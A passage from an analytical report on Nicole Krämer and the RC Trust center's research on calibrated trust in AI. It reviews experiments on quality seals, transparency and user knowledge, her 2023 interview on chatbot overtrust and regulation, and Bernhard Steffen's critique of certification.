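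The median investment was €65,000 with the verified adviser, compared with €50,000. This is a slight hint that people rely more on a verified system while reporting the same trust in it, but the evidence is too weak to show that. The researchers describe the result only as a difference in the sample, and their abstract also gives the available sum as €10,000, so at least one figure must be wrong.

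Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded, and this changed their trust substantially. A single result is weak evidence about an adviser, since a sound investment can lose money and a reckless one can make it. Participants gave almost no weight to the proof, which was stronger evidence, though it covered only whether the adviser respected the customer's preferences, not whether its advice was profitable.

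Another experiment, *Certified But Imperfect*, suggests that experience plays a similar role, but found that labels do raise trust at first. This report relies on a second-hand summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which does not name the researchers or show whether Krämer took part. According to the summary, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. Beforehand, trust averaged 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones, and people were slightly less vigilant with the certified ones. After use, the system's reliability mattered most. When systems performed badly, people were more disappointed by the certified ones and lost more trust in them. But the label also helped people accept correct advice from unreliable systems more often.

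The same kind of seal may work in one experiment and not in another because people's initial trust in the system differed. Tausch and colleagues describe a "trust tipping point", an idea from earlier research that a label can raise trust in a system that seems doubtful but adds nothing once the system seems trustworthy enough. Testing this explanation would require varying the starting level of trust.

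A quality label helps users trust systems appropriately only if better systems are more likely to earn it. If good and bad systems could carry the same label, a label that reliably raised trust would raise it in both. Whether a label helps therefore depends on how inspectors award it as well as on how users respond to it.

### Whether understanding helps

The 2023 survey by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller cites an experiment in which a more transparent model made users worse at catching its errors. An explanation can make a wrong answer look well founded, or take up attention that users need to check it. Transparency may still help engineers or auditors, who have the time and training to use it.

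In the skin-lesion experiment, participants who scored higher on an initial test of AI knowledge were not consistently better calibrated in judging the AI. But the test had only five questions and a reliability of 0.38, which is too low to identify the more knowledgeable participants with any confidence. Participants rated their own understanding of the system at 5.65 out of 7 before the task and 5.62 after it, so working through 15 cases, including several mistakes, did not make them feel less sure.

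DAISY, a three-year project on companies' use of cloud AI, began in September 2026 and has no results yet. It will study how employees think AI works, according to RC Trust's *Using AI Safely in Companies* (2026).

The experiments so far suggest that teaching people how a system works is not enough to calibrate their trust. Understanding may still help, since none of these experiments gave people a thorough understanding and then tested whether they could tell good outputs from bad. It doesn't seem strictly necessary, though. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, which requires no knowledge of the model. Feedback on results also affects trust, and did so more strongly than any label or introduction. But people can overreact to a single result, as the imaginary investors did, so they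 probably need a record of many results, preferably for the kind of task they have in mind.

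## What Krämer says the center is for

Krämer has explained her aims most fully in an interview with Barbara Steffen of METAFrame Technologies. Most of her other public statements are a sentence or two long, and the only account of several of her appearances is the center's paraphrase.

### When the interview took place

Krämer almost certainly gave the interview in October 2023 at AISoLA, a conference on AI, though it went online in 2025 and the book version, Krämer and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Psychology Expert Nicole Krämer*, is dated 2026. It belongs to a collection of 30 interviews built on the same questions. In the collection's *Preface* (2025), the editors Barbara Steffen, Edward Lee and Bernhard Steffen write that 23 of the interviews took place face to face over five days at AISoLA. Five followed online, and the last two were with chatbots. Krämer's was clearly one of the 23,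 since she recommends "meetings like this one" and Steffen asks her to look back on the last few days.

The first AISoLA ran in Crete from 23 to 28 October 2023, according to Steffen's *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*. The German Philosophical Society's notice, *AISoLA, Conference Track Responsible and Trusted AI*, dates the next one to the end of October 2024. That is too late for the interviews, because the editors were apparently already summarizing them in August 2024, when they last opened many of the web pages cited in their overview, *Let's Talk AI* (Steffen, Lee and Steffen, 2025).

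Krämer spoke 11 months after the release of ChatGPT and two years before she became director. Some of the wording may date from after the interview, because the interviewees edited the software's transcripts of the recordings and Krämer's list of references includes a paper accepted in 2024.

### The "giant field experiment"

In an undated statement published by UA Ruhr, Krämer compares everyday life with AI to "a giant field experiment", because people increasingly have to deal with systems that keep changing. The statement appears under her title as director, so the alliance probably posted it after October 2025. She commits the center to research showing that machine learning, data science, cybersecurity and psychology need one another. Together, these fields should improve the technology and help users trust it as much as it deserves.

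She had made the comparison more sharply in 2023, telling Steffen that large companies "do massive field studies" when they launch something like ChatGPT without having tested its trustworthiness. The later statement doesn't mention companies, perhaps because she was being more diplomatic as a director who speaks for three universities.

A product launch is like a field experiment in that people use the systems before anyone knows what the effects will be. It is worse in other respects, because researchers would normally ask for consent, keep a comparison group and publish what they found. None of the studies in Krämer's 2023 survey took place in the field, whereas companies can watch millions of people use a chatbot, so the companies she criticizes may have the best data on her question.

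Krämer said in the interview that psychologists and computer scientists should work together because calibration requires measuring both the technology and people's trust, so neither group can study it alone. This is a better reason for collaboration than an uncontrolled launch, which justifies more research or slower launches but not work across the two fields. She admitted she didn't know what they would know "in three years' time". Those three years ended in October 2026, and researchers can now measure reliability well for some narrow tasks but not for a chatbot in general.

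### Trust that a system does not deserve

When Steffen asked about ethics, Krämer said that people should use AI only when they can guarantee that it is trustworthy. The "most unethical aspect", she said, would be to deploy systems that don't deserve the trust people place in them.

Krämer probably meant something weaker than a literal guarantee, such as adequate testing for the intended use. Nobody can prove that a chatbot's advice is sound, so a literal guarantee would rule out every chatbot, and she also said that AI could be a great help to people. Her complaint about ChatGPT was that its makers had released it untested.

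Krämer's ranking of ethical failures concerns blame, so it is compatible with the center's position that undertrust can do as much harm as overtrust. Patients who refuse a good diagnostic program may suffer as much as patients who believe a bad one, but in the second case someone chose to put the bad program in front of them.

The supplier's blame should also depend on what it knew and did. Some people will overtrust a well-tested product despite clear warnings, but the supplier is then less at fault than if it had never tested the product. Krämer's short answer doesn't allow for this difference.

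### Machines that talk

Krämer thinks people trusted ChatGPT too much because it was so good at conversation. She told Steffen that a machine that talks seems human, so people "immediately apply all their social notions to it" and feel that it works like a person. This excessive trust lasted until it became obvious that ChatGPT made things up.

She draws here on a research tradition known as "computers are social actors", citing a 2000 paper by Nass and Moon. The tradition's central idea is that people respond socially to computers without thinking about it. This can lead to overtrust if people judge a chatbot's knowledge by its fluency, as they would a person's. Someone who speaks fluently and to the point about tax law usually knows something about it, but a chatbot can be fluent on the subject and still be wrong.

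The explanation is plausible, but the interview offers little evidence for it. Krämer cites an early survey about trust in ChatGPT and its adoption. A survey of users can't show by itself that they trusted the system more than it deserved. The later experiments in which participants overestimated language models' accuracy are better evidence of overtrust, but they don't show that conversation caused it. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same answers with and without the conversational manner.

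If Krämer is right about the mechanism, better models won't remove the problem. A more accurate system would deserve more of the trust people already place in it, but people would still judge it by its manner and have no more warning than before when it was wrong.

### Companies, regulation and the other disciplines

Steffen asked whether incentives could make companies behave better, or whether only regulation could. Krämer quoted her husband, who always says it's all about money. She doubted that companies would act for the greater good, and asked who would want to pay to make systems more trustworthy or to be more honest about how trustworthy they are. She concluded that "we probably need regulation".

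This argument is missing a step. Companies do have a reason to pay for reliability when customers can recognize it, as when a business tests several products before it buys one. Krämer's own account of overtrust supplies the missing step. Customers who already believe that a chatbot is reliable have no reason to pay more for one that really is, and an honest list of its errors might drive them away. So a company may lose sales by correcting overtrust in a bad product, even though it gains them by correcting undertrust in a good one.

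Being honest about an AI's weaknesses may reduce trust less than companies fear, though. In the skin-lesion experiment, people who had read a warning about those weaknesses trusted the AI no less than the others did.

Krämer didn't say what a law should require. Her two examples suggest different rules. One would make companies test their systems before release, and the other would make them publish how reliable the systems are. The second would be cheaper, but it would help only if users acted on the information, and the experiments on introductions and labels give little reason to expect that.

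She also wants ethicists to reflect on the normative side of the research and legal specialists to help with regulation. Her statement for UA Ruhr mentions neither field. The center has legal scholars in its cybersecurity area, but none of its four research areas is devoted to ethics. In the interview she called frameworks "always helpful" and wanted ethicists to take part, but she didn't propose any education in AI ethics. Steffen and colleagues overstate her position when they list her among those who argue for "structured educational frameworks in AI ethics".

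### No forecasts and no overall verdict

All the interviewees were asked how capable AI would become. Krämer replied that she had stopped making predictions. Two weeks before ChatGPT appeared, she would have told every journalist that an AI people could really talk to was "50 years away, or even more, let's make it 100".

This is an unusually frank admission, but someone who has badly underestimated a technology also has some reason to expect more of it next time, rather than give up forecasts. Bernhard Steffen, a computer scientist at TU Dortmund who founded AISoLA, was just as surprised by language models. In his own interview, *Let's Talk AI with Bernhard Steffen* (Steffen and Steffen, 2025), he rated AI's future capabilities at 10 out of 10, "or even more".

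Krämer also declined to place herself anywhere between utopia and dystopia. She said that as an empirical researcher she tends to avoid personal feelings about whether AI is good or bad for humankind, and looks at data on its positive and negative effects. She was not taking a position on catastrophic risk. But she does judge particular practices, and in the same conversation she objected to AI that patronizes people or exploits their data for profit. She said AI should help people decide better and work faster.

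Her reliance on data is slightly at odds with her complaint about field studies, because most data on how AI affects people come from people who already use it. Tests before release can provide some evidence, but they can hardly show effects that take years to develop or that appear only when millions of people use the same system.

### From social scoring to chatbots

Krämer's public emphasis has changed since the center began. When its lecture series launched on 23 May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT was released, she talked about social scoring, in which a state rates its citizens' behavior. HGI quotes her as calling its use in Shanghai one of "the most questionable examples" of an increasingly digital society. She said it also illustrated the tension between digital technology and social acceptance.

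By 2026 her subject was AI that people choose to use. On 12 March she was due to join a panel at the state's consumer protection ministry in Düsseldorf about people who ask a chatbot for advice instead of searching the web. According to RC Trust's account, published the day before, the panel was to discuss what consumers should know about chatbots and whether European AI regulation and consumer law are sufficient. The center paraphrases Krämer as pointing to the risks when people overestimate AI or form parasocial relationships with it, meaning one-sided attachments like a viewer's to a television presenter. Both risks fit her explanation of why people trusted ChatGPT.

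On 18 June 2026 the German Psychological Society held a conference in Berlin on human-centered AI in education, work and health. Krämer and Nikol Rummel, of Ruhr University Bochum and the research institute CAIS, planned the program and opened the event. Besides psychologists, the organizers invited politicians, government officials, campaign groups and people who work on AI regulation, according to CAIS's *Psychology and AI conference on the human centered approach to artificial intelligence*. RC Trust reports, without quoting either of them, that Krämer and Rummel argued that designers of AI need psychological theories and findings. The many experiments in which trust and performance diverge support this argument, though psychologists have an interest in making it.

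Krämer spoke to a committee of the chamber of industry and commerce in Duisburg on 10 November 2026. According to RC Trust's *What can AI research offer businesses*, she emphasized that technical progress alone doesn't make AI trustworthy, and that people's views of AI and their ability to use it competently matter just as much.

The committee also discussed an "AI certification seal" that would help businesses and consumers judge a system's reliability and data protection. RC Trust doesn't attribute the idea to Krämer or anyone else. She would have had reason to be cautious about it, since her group found that seals generally made no difference to trust.

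In 2023 Krämer put the burden mainly on companies and regulators, whereas the Duisburg account puts more of it on competent users. This difference may be due to the audience of business people or the choices of the center's writer, Patrick Wilking, and it is not enough evidence that she has changed her mind. Her colleague Magdalena Wischnewski focuses more on the user than Krämer does, saying in RC Trust's *Understanding AI through the human factor* that trust must be "appropriate, informed, and aligned with what a system can actually do".

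### Public acceptance and calibrated trust

The politicians who fund the center want something slightly different from it. In a video message for the opening in November 2025, state premier Hendrik Wüst called public acceptance crucial to making North Rhine-Westphalia an "AI hotspot". According to RC Trust, he said, "Only if people trust new technologies can we harness their full potential". Science minister Ina Brandes said the question was now how, not whether, such technologies would become part of everyday life.

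If people overrate a system, the center's research on calibrated trust should lower their trust in it, and some of them should then stop using it. Whether to use any particular system therefore remains an open question. A study of German news coverage, summarized in ZeMKI's *Kim Lisa Ermler veröffentlicht neuen Artikel* (2026), found that talk of trustworthy AI raises the issue of unequal power but also legitimizes certain companies and regions as suppliers. The study isn't about RC Trust, though Wüst's hopes for his state are an example of how a region can benefit from the term.

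Wüst's claim is also factually doubtful. After AISoLA, the organizers surveyed attendees and received just over 40 responses. Steffen and colleagues report that 61.1% disagreed with the statement "I trust AI applications", but 63.2% used such applications often or always. Halm's *Je KI, desto misstrauischer*, in the trade magazine iBusiness, also reports a survey in which people used AI more without accepting it more. The AISoLA sample is small and far from typical, and a person who uses AI daily and checks every answer might well deny trusting it, even though their level of trust may be perfectly calibrated.

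A better version of Wüst's argument is that people gain the most from AI when they can hand over a whole task, because they save little time if they check everything. This requires both trust and a system that deserves it. Krämer's position in the interview was more limited than Wüst's. She said that in many contexts trust decides whether people use AI, but on Instagram or TikTok they often don't know that AI is involved and can't really choose.

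Her appearance in 2022 seems closer to the politicians' view, but that impression comes from HGI's wording, not hers. Directly after her remark about Shanghai, HGI writes that research should find out how innovations can "meet with interest and acceptance among people". If this is a fair summary of her talk, she treated acceptance as something to be won for a technology. In the words HGI quotes, Krämer only describes a tension, and her example is a system that many people would be right to reject. Müller, who spoke with her, said that they did not want to accept applications simply because they were technically possible.

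The 2022 remarks are compatible with calibrated trust, but they raise a question it doesn't answer. Suppose a social scoring system rated everybody accurately and never broke down. People who trusted it to do so would be well calibrated, but they could still object to living under it. Acceptance in this sense depends on a system's purpose as well as its performance. Krämer returned to purpose at the end of the Steffen interview, when she said that AI has to be "for the people", but that idea plays almost no part in her field's measures of calibration.

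### Whether one approach can suit everyone

Steffen asked whether calibrated trust depends on the individual. Krämer said she hoped not, "because then we would struggle to implement calibrated trust in a system". But she told UA Ruhr that her research area focuses on how individuals understand AI and develop trust in it, and she has studied personality traits.

The hope is partly reasonable. A system's accuracy on a given task doesn't depend on who is using it, so it can be the same target for wary and trusting users. It is less clear how to bring both to that target. In the skin-lesion experiment, everyone had learned the AI's overall accuracy, but people who were generally more willing to trust AI still rated it higher. Shared information may reduce individual differences without removing them.

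In their 2023 survey, Krämer and her co-authors favored adaptive designs, which may offer a solution. Such a design treats people differently, but it follows one rule and needs no personality test.

### A computer scientist's reply

The closest thing to published criticism of this approach comes from Bernhard Steffen, in the same collection. He says psychologists study ways to increase trust, such as quality seals, "without caring about the properties of a system". He recalls a psychologist's talk at AISoLA about such a study, and was relieved that the seal had little effect. Steffen and Steffen don't name the speaker, but the result matches the one Wischnewski and Krämer published in 2024.

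He illustrates the danger with the TÜV, the inspection body that Germans know from regular checks on their cars. It also certifies software, but he considers those checks superficial and says they mostly concern how developers work. People therefore trust its software certification because of its reputation in another field. As a technician, he finds this unacceptable, though he concedes that nobody can check all software properly and that things have gone fairly well so far.

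This is a sound warning about seals, and Krämer would presumably agree, since she condemns trust without trustworthiness most. It is weaker as a criticism of the experiments, because researchers have to vary the seal and keep the system the same to find out what a seal does. It would be a mistake, though, to recommend seals because they raise trust. Steffen is not hostile to the center. He praises its interdisciplinary work, and its support helped the editors finish the book.

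He understands calibrated trust differently, too. He thinks people must also adjust their trust to how critical the application is, because a self-driving car requires more trust than a program that draws pictures. The editors' overview obscures this difference by attributing to both of them the view that trust depends on the intended application.

If a car and a drawing program each work properly 95% of the time, a well-calibrated user in Krämer's sense expects 95% from both. That user should still be willing to use the drawing program but refuse to get into the car. Steffen's point is therefore better understood as one about reliance. Knowing how far to trust a system isn't enough to decide whether to use it, because that also depends on what happens when it fails.
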